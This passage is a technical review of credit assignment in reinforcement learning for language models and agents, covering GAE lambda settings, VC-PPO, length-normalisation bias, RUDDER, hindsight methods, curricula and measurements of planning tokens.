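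If the critic's estimate instead stays at 0.5 until the result arrives, choosing plan A no longer changes the estimate. The only information about the plan then comes from the final reward, whose contribution is multiplied by λ to the power of the delay. With λ = 0.95, that factor is about 0.006 after 100 steps and 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000. If the critic's estimates also contain random errors, the errors over the next few dozen steps determine almost all of the plan's credit.

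A critic's value estimate may also rise only after the model has finished writing a good plan. If the rise comes 50 tokens after the decisive word, only 8% of it is passed back to that word with λ = 0.95, and 61% with λ = 0.99. Schulman and colleagues note that a λ below 1 biases the update only when the critic is inaccurate, unlike γ. In their experiments, the best λ was also much lower than the best γ, probably because λ introduced far less bias than γ when the critic was reasonably accurate.

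### When the critic starts out wrong

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that these settings could ruin training on long reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. They followed common PPO practice by setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. As soon as training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME fell.

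Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic's estimates at different token positions. The reward model had been trained to score only finished answers, so it tended to give less complete responses lower scores. When it was used as a critic, its estimates therefore rose as the response progressed. GAE credited tokens for this rise at every step, and the earliest tokens received the largest upward bias. This extra credit came from their position, regardless of the quality of the plan they expressed. The model learned to favour these tokens and stopped writing long solutions.

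The first of two fixes, *value pretraining*, trains the critic to predict the actual final rewards of sampled responses before the policy starts to change. This corresponds to λ = 1. The second, *decoupled GAE*, keeps λ = 1 for the critic, so the final reward reaches its estimates for early tokens at full strength, but uses a lower λ for the policy to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues call PPO with both fixes VC-PPO.

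The VC-PPO paper reports that the AIME score rose from 5.6% with plain PPO to 49.0% with VC-PPO (48.8% in the results table), but the PPO run had a length limit of about 8,000 tokens and the VC-PPO run had one of about 16,000. At the shorter limit, VC-PPO scored 41.9%.

| Method, with the shorter limit | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
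| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The version without decoupling also scored 29.4%, which suggests that it used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. Accuracy also varied with the length of pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic may overfit if pretraining continues too long.

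Their ablation table has no score for removing value pretraining alone, but a follow-up from the same company does. In *VAPO* (2025), which adds several other changes, removing value pretraining cut the AIME score from 60 to 11 and brought back the collapse. Removing decoupled GAE cut the score to 33.

With a policy λ of 0.99, the final reward has almost no direct weight on a token several thousand positions earlier, so any useful credit for the opening of a long solution must have come through the critic. Accuracy may have improved over λ = 1 because the critic gave higher values to good plans, but less noisy credit for later tokens could also explain the gain. The accuracy scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

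Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy update. Their derivation shows this only for the estimate subtracted as a baseline. The critic's later estimates remain in the credit whenever the policy's λ is below 1, and according to Schulman and colleagues' analysis, errors in those estimates can still bias the update.

### What later systems use for lambda

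*VAPO* makes λ depend on the length of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. A token's credit comes mainly from changes in the critic's estimates over the next 5% of the response, whatever its length. Removing this adjustment cut the AIME score from 60 to 45. But at either length, the final reward still has a weight of about two parts in a billion in the first token's credit, so credit for the opening plan depends on the critic as much as before.

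*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) counts the delay in segments instead of tokens. The method starts a new segment wherever the model produces a token it gave a low probability, since such tokens often mark a new step in the reasoning. Credit shrinks by a factor of λ only at these boundaries. If 1,000 tokens contain 50 segments and λ is 0.95, the final reward's weight at the first token is about 0.08, compared with 5 × 10⁻²³ when credit shrinks at every token.

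Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model under several settings and averaged its scores over four sets of competition problems. PPO scored 38.8% with λ = 1, 38.9% with the length-dependent λ and 41.0% with segments. The advantage of the length-dependent λ almost disappeared here, so the best setting appears to depend on the model and the rest of the training method.

Other systems use λ = 1. Gong and colleagues cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reasoning project that used PPO with γ and λ both set to 1, and *TPPO* (2026) uses the same settings in its analysis of how value changes during a response. With these settings, the opening plan's advantage is the full final reward minus the critic's initial estimate, so it includes all the noise from later steps.

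### Dividing by length

Unlike γ and λ, length weighting treats every position in a rollout alike. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts, so each token's contribution is divided by the length of its rollout. A token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight it would have in a 1,000-token answer with the same credit. Each token of the opening plan therefore gets the same weight as later tokens in the same answer, but that weight shrinks as the work after the plan gets longer.

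Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that this length weighting reinforces short correct answers more than long ones, so the model learns to be brief when it is right. The weighting also penalizes wrong answers less the longer they are, which teaches the model to write at length when it is wrong.

Dividing by length can reverse the average push on a plan, because length often depends on what happens after the plan. Suppose successful attempts under plan A take 10,000 tokens, while failures under plan A and all attempts under plan B take 1,000. The success rates are 60% and 40% as before, and a 1,000-token answer has a weight of 1 while a 10,000-token answer has a weight of 0.1. The average push towards plan A then falls from +0.05 to −0.0175. Training would weaken the better plan, and more trajectories would make this more certain.

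Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which divides every rollout by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length. It also stops dividing the credits by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a division that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after its reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. They tested both changes together, so the results do not isolate the effect of removing the length division.

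Liu and colleagues also found this problem in PPO. All five popular open-source implementations they checked divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias in GRPO and reports a similar effect in a simpler fine-tuning method, where models produced longer answers when trained on wrong answers as well as right ones.

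*VAPO* uses another correction from an earlier method, DAPO. It averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each token has the same weight regardless of the length of its rollout. Averaging within each rollout first lowered the AIME score from 60 to 53.

Developers have not settled on one approach. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes averaging within each rollout as part of GRPO's loss. It argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers usually balance. It argues that the effect is larger in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole responses at once. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the bias can visibly affect answer length in GRPO too.

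### Why noise is the main difficulty for language models

Language-model training mostly avoids discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to avoid penalising long answers relative to short ones. As a partial exception, several systems for learning from human feedback use a γ slightly below 1 inside GAE to reduce noise but leave the final reward undiscounted, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

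Gradually lengthening the horizon by raising γ during training, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, is also less attractive when the only reward comes at the end. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a γ below 1 would suppress the signal that training depends on, and that changing γ during training would keep altering the scale of the reward.

When the discount factor γ is 1, delay does not shrink the reward that reaches the opening plan. Language models' difficulty with early steps therefore comes mainly from the noise of later steps rather than from discounting, and a longer horizon cannot reduce that difficulty.

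## Experiments where the correct credit is known

Researchers study how noise affects credit for early actions by building tasks in which they know which early action earns the reward. They can then vary the delay and the noise and see whether training still strengthens that action. Many of these tasks also give rewards for unrelated work along the way, which adds noise that a task with a single final reward doesn't have.

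### A key, some apples and a door

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduces several such tasks in a simulated first-person world. In Key-to-Door, the agent starts near a key but earns nothing for picking it up. It then collects apples, worth 5 points each, in an unrelated middle phase. Finally, it reaches a door that opens only if it has the key, and it collects the reward behind the door if it can open it.

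Without discounting, a policy gradient credits the key pickup with every later reward, including the apples. Hung and colleagues estimate the effect on the update for the first phase:

SNR² ≈ (size of the average update)² / (C × variance of the apple reward + variance without apples)

C does not depend on the rewards. When the apples cause most of the noise, doubling their variance doubles the number of trajectories needed.

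The experiments agreed qualitatively with this. When the apple total varied little, a simple recurrent network with γ = 1 learned to fetch the key, so the delay alone did not prevent learning. Its performance fell steadily as the variance increased.

In a second task, Active Visual Match, the agent has to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, collect apples for 30 seconds (about 450 steps), and then pick the matching square from a set. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with an external memory and a γ close to 1 learned the task. When each apple was worth 1 point, an agent with γ = 0.998 still learned it, but more slowly. When each apple was worth 5 points, the apple total had a variance of 630 (a standard deviation of about 25 points), and no standard agent learned to look for the square.

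Their remedy, *Temporal Value Transport* (TVT), uses the agent's memory to bypass the apples. The agent stores a compressed record of each moment. At the door, it must predict its coming reward, and it learns to retrieve the record of the key because that improves the prediction. When a retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm adds a share of the value predicted at the door to the reward at the remembered moment. Ordinary discounted training can then strengthen the key pickup because it has its own reward.

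Agents with TVT learned both tasks. They learned Active Visual Match faster than standard agents trained without apple rewards. In Key-to-Door, the return used to credit first-phase actions had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return. TVT also worked in a task with two separate delays, where a key opened a door to a coloured square that the agent had to match later.

TVT gives credit to moments that help predict reward, and in these tasks those moments also caused the reward. In other tasks, a moment can help predict reward without causing it. If a sign near the start showed how valuable the day's prize was, remembering the sign would improve the prediction, and TVT would reward whatever the agent happened to be doing when it saw the sign. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that spurious retrievals can bias learning, and on one ordinary task the agent did slightly worse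 with TVT than without it. The agent also has to pick up the key by chance a few times before TVT can reinforce that action.

### Remembering is a different problem

An agent may fail a long task because it forgets what happened, or because training assigns the wrong credit to its actions. Hung and colleagues separated these causes with a passive version of the matching task, in which the agent starts facing the coloured square. It has to remember the colour, but no early action needs credit. An agent with γ = 0.96, for which rewards more than a few seconds away hardly count, solved this version in roughly the same number of trajectories for delays from 0 to 60 seconds.

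Key-to-Door has the opposite requirements. The best action at the end is to walk to the door whatever happened earlier, so the agent needs no memory to act well, but learning to pick up the key requires assigning credit across the whole delay. A better memory therefore may not improve credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) examines the same distinction between memory and credit assignment in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

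### RUDDER: paying for changes in the forecast

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) argue that delay harms the two standard ways of estimating value for different reasons. One of them, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate towards the estimate at the next step, so the effect of a final reward spreads back only one step at a time. They prove that the number of updates needed to correct the early estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

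The learning rate affects how severe this is. Take a fixed chain of steps that always ends in a reward of 1, with all estimates starting at 0. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate ten steps before the last one reaches half its correct value after about 107 trajectories, and this number grows in proportion to the delay. If each estimate is instead the plain average of its past targets, reaching half the correct value takes roughly 24,000 trajectories, and the number grows exponentially with the delay.

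Monte Carlo learning uses the complete observed return, so the final reward affects the first step's value estimate immediately, but so does all the noise from later steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer who wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. Delivery costs vary with the weather, so the repairer has to average over many sales to see the difference between brands.

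RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the final return at every step of a trajectory, then gives the agent the change in the prediction as an immediate reward. With an accurate predictor, the agent in the repair example from the first section would receive +0.1 as soon as it chose plan A and −0.5 when it deleted the file. A correction at the end adds any difference between the actual return and the last prediction, so the total reward for each trajectory and the best policy stay the same.

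The team tested RUDDER on three small tasks with adjustable or fixed delays:

- In a grid world, the agent can walk to a bomb and defuse it, which earns 1,000 points half the time, but only at the end. Moving away from the bomb earns small rewards at once.
- In a task called The Choice, the agent picks one of two branches of a tree and then moves at random. Each node it visits adds to a total that arrives at the end.
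- In Trace-Back, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair costs 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately.

Of the three tasks, The Choice is the most like choosing a plan. In each task, the team measured how many trajectories a method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return, over 100 trials. RUDDER needed significantly fewer than every alternative, including TD methods with λ = 0.9 and, where the team tested it, Monte Carlo learning. Its lead over Monte Carlo learning appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

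All three tasks are small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that in larger tasks, errors in the predictor turn into false rewards. Their recurrent network also has trouble with very long sequences. On 52 Atari video games, where nobody knows the correct credit, adding RUDDER to PPO raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23. The team reports the clearest gains on games with long delays.

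### Credit in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) starts from a different comparison: how much likelier does an action look once the outcome is known? In the repair example, the agent chooses plan A half the time, and plans A and B succeed 60% and 40% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the outcome, the probability of plan A is 0.5.
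2. Among successful trajectories, the share that used plan A is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.
3. The ratio of the two is 1.2 for plan A. For plan B it is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
4. Each ratio multiplies the reward, and the result serves as the credit for that plan, whichever plan the agent actually used.

Averaged over successes and failures, the credits are 0.6 and 0.4, the true values of the two plans. The pushes on the plan choice compare as follows:

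| Plan and result | Share of trajectories | REINFORCE push towards A, baseline 0.5 | Hindsight push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 30% | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| A, failure | 20% | −0.25 | 0 |
| B, success | 20% | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| B, failure | 30% | +0.25 | 0 |

Both pushes average +0.05, but the hindsight push has about a fifth of the standard deviation and is never in the wrong direction. It favours plan A even after a success under plan B, because successes usually come from plan A.

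The table uses a known value of 0.6, but in practice the learner has to estimate this value. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training a network to predict which action the agent took in an earlier state, given that state and a later one. This is ordinary supervised learning, but the correct prediction changes whenever the policy changes.

The original method mostly works with later states rather than with success or failure. It adds up future rewards as usual but multiplies each one by the hindsight ratio for the state in which it arrived (*Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, 2022). One of the original test tasks is a chain where every state offers a shortcut to the goal. Hindsight credit helped more on this task when the policy took the long route more often, because the update also adjusts actions the agent did not take.

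### When the later state reveals too much

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found a flaw in using states to assign credit. In a key-to-door task, the state has to include whether the agent holds the key, so every later state reveals whether the agent picked it up, even while it is collecting apples. The hindsight probability is then 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the alternative, so the key pickup gets credit or blame for every apple.

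If every sequence of actions leads deterministically to a different state, a simplified version of the state-based method is provably identical to REINFORCE. A language model's full context is this kind of state because it contains every token the model has written. The state-based method would therefore not improve on REINFORCE if it used the full context as its state.

Their alternative, *Counterfactual Contribution Analysis* (COCOA), assigns credit using the reward itself, or learned features of the object that produced it, instead of the later state. Picking up the key gets no credit for apples, which are equally likely with or without it, but does get credit for the treasure, which is likely only with the key.

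Meulemans and colleagues reduced key-to-door to a one-dimensional track, with the key at the first step and the door 100 steps later, to check the credit itself. The track is small enough to calculate the exact policy gradient with dynamic programming, which works backwards through every state. They could then compare each method's estimates with the exact gradient, and give each method perfect versions of the quantities it would normally have to learn.

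When the methods were given exact values for the quantities they normally have to learn, the reward-based version of COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method with a perfect critic for every action. State-based hindsight did barely better than REINFORCE, and neither learned to pick up the key consistently in the time available. When the methods had to learn these quantities with neural networks, COCOA still needed the fewest trajectories. As the distance to the door grew, the signal-to-noise ratio of state-based hindsight and the other baselines fell, while COCOA's stayed fairly stable.

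COCOA depends on telling rewards apart. When the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple, the version that used only the reward's value performed worse, while the version with learned features kept working.

Key-to-door also makes hindsight unusually easy, because the agent can't reach the treasure without the key. In most tasks, success is weaker evidence of which plan the agent used. If plans A and B succeed 55% and 50% of the time, a success raises the probability that the agent used plan A only from 50% to 52.4%. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 1,800 successful trajectories, so the hindsight model needs about as much data as a direct comparison of the plans. It can need less only by applying what it learned in other situations.

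### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA applies hindsight only to later rewards. It gives each action full credit for the reward that arrives with it, as REINFORCE does. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can bring the noise back and proposes R-HCA, which also applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards.

The main test, Umbrella, has 50 steps and two possible actions. The first action and a context shown to the agent at the start determine whether the final reward is +0.02 or −0.02. Later actions have no effect, but almost every step gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. The sum of these random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the right first action earns only 0.04 more than the wrong one. Comparing the two actions directly in both contexts would take nearly 10,000 trajectories, or about 490,000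 steps, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Even with a perfect hindsight model, COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA, because it kept crediting the later actions with the random rewards that came with them. With learned models and 500,000 training steps, R-HCA learned fastest, followed by COCOA and then by actor-critic methods with λ at 0, 0.8 and 1.

When the only reward comes at the end, the correction matters much less. R-HCA and COCOA then give identical credit at every step before the last, including the steps of an opening plan.

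Ramesh and colleagues also varied delay and noise separately, in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. The paddle locks after a set number of steps, and every step before the end adds a random reward.

| | Paddle locks after 4 of about 40 steps | Paddle never locks early |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards of ±1.5 | R-HCA far ahead; actor-critic almost fails | Actor-critic competitive |
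| Random rewards of ±0.5 | R-HCA loses its advantage | Actor-critic ahead |

When noise was low, the actor-critic was the strongest method at nearly every delay. On Lunar Lander, a standard task in which frequent rewards depend on several things at once, all the hindsight methods performed far worse than the actor-critic. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the model could not identify which action had produced which reward. Hindsight methods therefore have an advantage when long delays and noisy intermediate rewards occur together.

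### Changing only the horizon

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured how much a longer horizon hinders learning while keeping the task the same. The agent labels handwritten digits and immediately gets 1 point for each correct label. Each digit is independent of the others, so the correct credit for a label is only its own point.

They set λ to 1 and used γ to control how many later points also counted towards each label, with a horizon h between 1 and 256. At h = 1, each label gets only its own point. At longer horizons it also gets credit for later labels that it could not have influenced. Their derivation gives the variance of the update as roughly

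variance = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise of the task itself, and B is the noise from wrong credit. Except at the shortest horizons, both this and the predicted number of samples are nearly linear in the horizon.

The number of labels needed to reach 99% accuracy grew almost linearly with the horizon length h, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the number fell as h increased, which Hilton and colleagues attributed to a problem with the training settings.

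The result supports the second section's linear argument about noise, because each extra step in this task adds another independent reward. That doesn't happen in a task whose only reward is a final 0 or 1. The agent also never has to learn from a distant result in the digit task, so the experiment measures only how much looking too far ahead hurts learning when nothing useful lies that far ahead. As Hilton and colleagues point out, the experiment also leaves out exploration.

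### Chains of school problems

*H1* applies a controlled task of this kind to language models. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on chains of up to five school mathematics problems. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet in the next problem. They rewarded only the final answer. The prompt listed the problems in order, so the model had to carry out a plan but not choose one.

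The curriculum trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. The team compared it with three other ways of spending the same amount of computing. The table gives the percentage of test chains that each model solved:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
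| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The curriculum also helped on chains longer than those it included. On chains of six to eight, the trained model outperformed the original even when each had 128 attempts per chain. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned new skills rather than just using old ones more reliably. In a separate comparison, curricula with fewer long chains and more short ones worked nearly as well but needed more training.

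Another kind of curriculum, used in *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), starts an agent near the end of a known successful trajectory and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. By the time the agent practises the early steps, it can usually finish the task from the states they lead to, so the result depends less on later mistakes. The first stage therefore requires successful trajectories, but in a second stage the agent trains on its own trajectories from the original start. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 90.1% of simulated household tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. The GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper. The method also changes how training assigns credit, so the gain is not due to the curriculum alone.

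In line with an important part of its theory, *H1* found that training on shorter chains raised the model's success rate on the next length before it had practised that length. Each new stage therefore began with more successes to learn from. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%. After training on chains of up to four, it solved 9.2% of five-problem chains, up from 3.6%.

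The failure of direct training is harder to explain. Motwani and colleagues attribute it to a lack of signal. But by their own formula, the signal matches the noise with only about 28 trajectories at a success rate of 3.6%, so training on chains of five should have been slow rather than useless. The scores for five-problem chains are all multiples of 1/336, which suggests a test of 336 chains. In that case, the model solved 12 before training, 5 after direct training and 33 after the curriculum. The drop from 12 to 5 could be chance, but the gap between 5 and 33 is too large to be.

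The results of mixed training fit the theory even less well. The training included many short chains that the model could often solve, yet the model's score on two-problem chains fell from 35.1% to 12.7%. Weak signal on long chains would not by itself make the model lose an ability it already had. Unstable training is a more likely cause, and the formula does not cover it.

The final stage, on chains of five, raised the score at that length only from 9.2% to 9.8%, or about two more chains solved. The five-problem score was about half the four-problem score both before training (53%) and after the full curriculum (52%). This comparison is rough because the two lengths have separate test sets, but it suggests that the model improved on chains of five mainly by getting the first four problems right more often.

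## Observations of language models: does planning get stronger during training?

Evidence about planning in language models working through competition problems is indirect because nobody knows which steps lead to the reward, unlike in key-to-door and the chained school problems. Some researchers resample a model's reasoning to find which sentences change the answer. Others track the wording of the reasoning during training for signs that planning has improved.

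### Sentences that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer. The model had 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences.

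For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a replacement. They counted only replacements whose meaning differed from the original. The sentence's *counterfactual importance* is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

Sentences in which the model stated a plan or expressed doubt, including by backtracking, were more important on average than sentences in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence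 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most. Sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number, appears unimportant because that decision helps only after the model has done the conversion.

The result is limited evidence about early planning, because a plan that makes the answer wrong can have as much counterfactual importance as one that makes it right. Planning sentences can also come anywhere in an attempt; sentence 13, for example, changed the plan after a false start. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that reasoning models often return to an idea after an experimenter removes it, and proposes measuring what happens when the idea is kept out of the whole attempt. The original measure suits credit assignment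 better, though, because writing an idea at a given point gives little advantage if the model would soon have had it anyway.

### Tokens where the reasoning could fork

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use *entropy* to find important steps. The entropy at a token is zero when the model gives one option all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more options. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy, which they call *forking tokens*, were typically words that connect or redirect the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait".

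They then trained three models with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, using updates only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Updates from all tokens | Updates from the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens, those with low entropy, gave much worse results. The update rule explains part of this pattern. In Williams's two-option case, the update is half the credit when both options are equally likely, but only a thousandth of it when the model chooses an option it had given a 99.9% probability. Many low-entropy tokens therefore contribute little to ordinary training. This does not explain why the larger models improved when the researchers left those tokens out. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that leaving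 them out helped the models keep exploring. The models also wrote longer answers.

After 1,360 training steps, 87% of the 14-billion-parameter model's highest-entropy positions, where it is most uncertain about the next token, were the same as before training. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changes which tokens the model favors at positions that were already uncertain. But the choice of token at these positions may not affect the plan. A model can be uncertain whether to write "so" or "thus" and reach the same answer either way.

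### Tracking planning phrases through training

The most direct claim that planning improves under outcome rewards comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*. They identify planning by its characteristic phrases, in three steps:

1. They collect every sequence of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
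2. They group sequences with similar meanings, using a model that represents each one as a point in space.
3. They keep the 20% of groups that occur in the most solutions.

They call the phrases in these groups *strategic grams*. Examples are "let's try a different angle" and "the problem asks for". Tokens inside these phrases count as planning tokens, and all others count as *execution tokens*.

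Wang, Xu and colleagues describe two overlapping phases of training across eight language and vision-language models. In the first, the model quickly becomes more confident about execution tokens, and their entropy falls. In the second, the *semantic entropy* of its strategic grams rises, which means it uses different planning phrases more evenly. Accuracy and answer length rise at the same time, while the variety of steps that follow a given phrase stays about the same. They conclude that the model first masters basic procedures and then improves mainly by exploring strategies.

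Not every model went through both phases. In stronger models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the first phase was short or missing. Llama-3.1-8B-Base became more confident in its execution but did not go on to explore more strategies, and its accuracy stalled and eventually fell.

The team also asked another model, GPT-4o, to choose the main cause of each failed attempt, and grouped the causes into planning errors and other errors. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall at all.

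Their comparison with forking tokens shows why entropy alone is a poor guide to planning. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The second figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. These figures imply that planning tokens make up less than 6% of all tokens.

### How far the phrases can be trusted

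Phrase matching detects planning language, which may differ from planning itself. The published list includes single words such as "but", "so", "now" and "since", although the described procedure collects sequences of at least three words. A "so" before a line of arithmetic therefore counts as planning. The semantic entropy curve kept its shape when the team removed 30% of the phrases at random, so the result does not depend on a few particular phrases. However, the remaining 70% contained the same mixture of planning phrases and connecting words.

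Answer length also complicates the measure. Longer answers have room for more kinds of phrases, so semantic entropy can rise with length even if the model's plans are no better.

The error labels have a similar weakness, because GPT-4o's instructions put failures of self-criticism in the same category as flawed plans. More checking near the end of an attempt could therefore reduce "planning errors" even if the opening plan stayed the same. GPT-4o also compared each failed attempt with a reference solution and had to choose a single main cause, which is difficult when a weak plan and an arithmetic slip both contributed. If planning errors were more common than the other kind at the start of training, their number would also fall by more even if both kinds decreased by the same percentage.

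### Extra credit for planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that GRPO wastes effort by treating all tokens alike. Their alternative, *Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment* (HICRA), is one of several methods that change the credit for selected tokens. If A is the credit GRPO would give, a planning token receives:

A + 0.2 × |A|

In a group where half the attempts succeed, planning tokens receive +1.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, instead of GRPO's +1 and −1.

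HICRA's softer penalty for failed attempts can strengthen an unhelpful habit. Suppose half of all attempts in a group succeed, but only 45% of those containing the phrase "let's try a different angle" do. The phrase's average credit is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 under GRPO, but 0.45 × 1.2 − 0.55 × 0.8 = +0.10 under HICRA. Training with HICRA then favours the phrase over wording that is not on the list.

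HICRA pushes the model towards phrases that sound like planning in general, but it does not help the model choose between two plans that are both on the list. When half the group succeeds, its formula is equivalent to lowering the baseline for planning tokens from 0.5 to 0.4. Because the baseline drops for both plans, the average comparison between them stays the same. At other success rates, HICRA also rescales the credit, but this affects signal and noise equally, so the credit is no better at showing which plan works.

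That push helped most of the models in the study. The averages below give equal weight to the six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | HICRA | HICRA minus GRPO on single tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 72.7 | 74.7 | −0.7 to +5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 45.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 | +0.2 to +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | +2.3 to +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4 | 38.5 | 42.2 | +1.8 to +8.4 |
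| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8 | 22.5 | 23.0 | −1.4 to +2.1 |

HICRA gave Llama no clear advantage and made its training unstable. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that extra planning is counterproductive if a model cannot reliably carry out its plans. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, they list the scores of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses PPO without extra credit for planning phrases. Its average of 42.0 was almost the same as HICRA's, and the two had identical scores on four of the six tests.

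The team attributes HICRA's gains to broader exploration of strategies, and measured higher semantic entropy with HICRA than with GRPO. The gains are therefore evidence that more planning language helps some models, but they do not show that GRPO gave good plans too little credit.

### When reasoning stops depending on the problem

Rising semantic entropy also does not show whether training reliably strengthens the better plan for each problem. If training did this, the model's choice of plan on any one problem would become more predictable, but variety across all problems could still rise if different problems needed different plans. Variety could also rise because the model chose less consistently among plans on every problem.

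Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate them with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the context the model sees before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning it writes. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the context, and H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the context stays the same. If I(X; Z) falls close to zero while H(Z | X) stays high, the model writes varied reasoning that would fit any problem equally well. *RAGEN-2* calls this *template collapse*.

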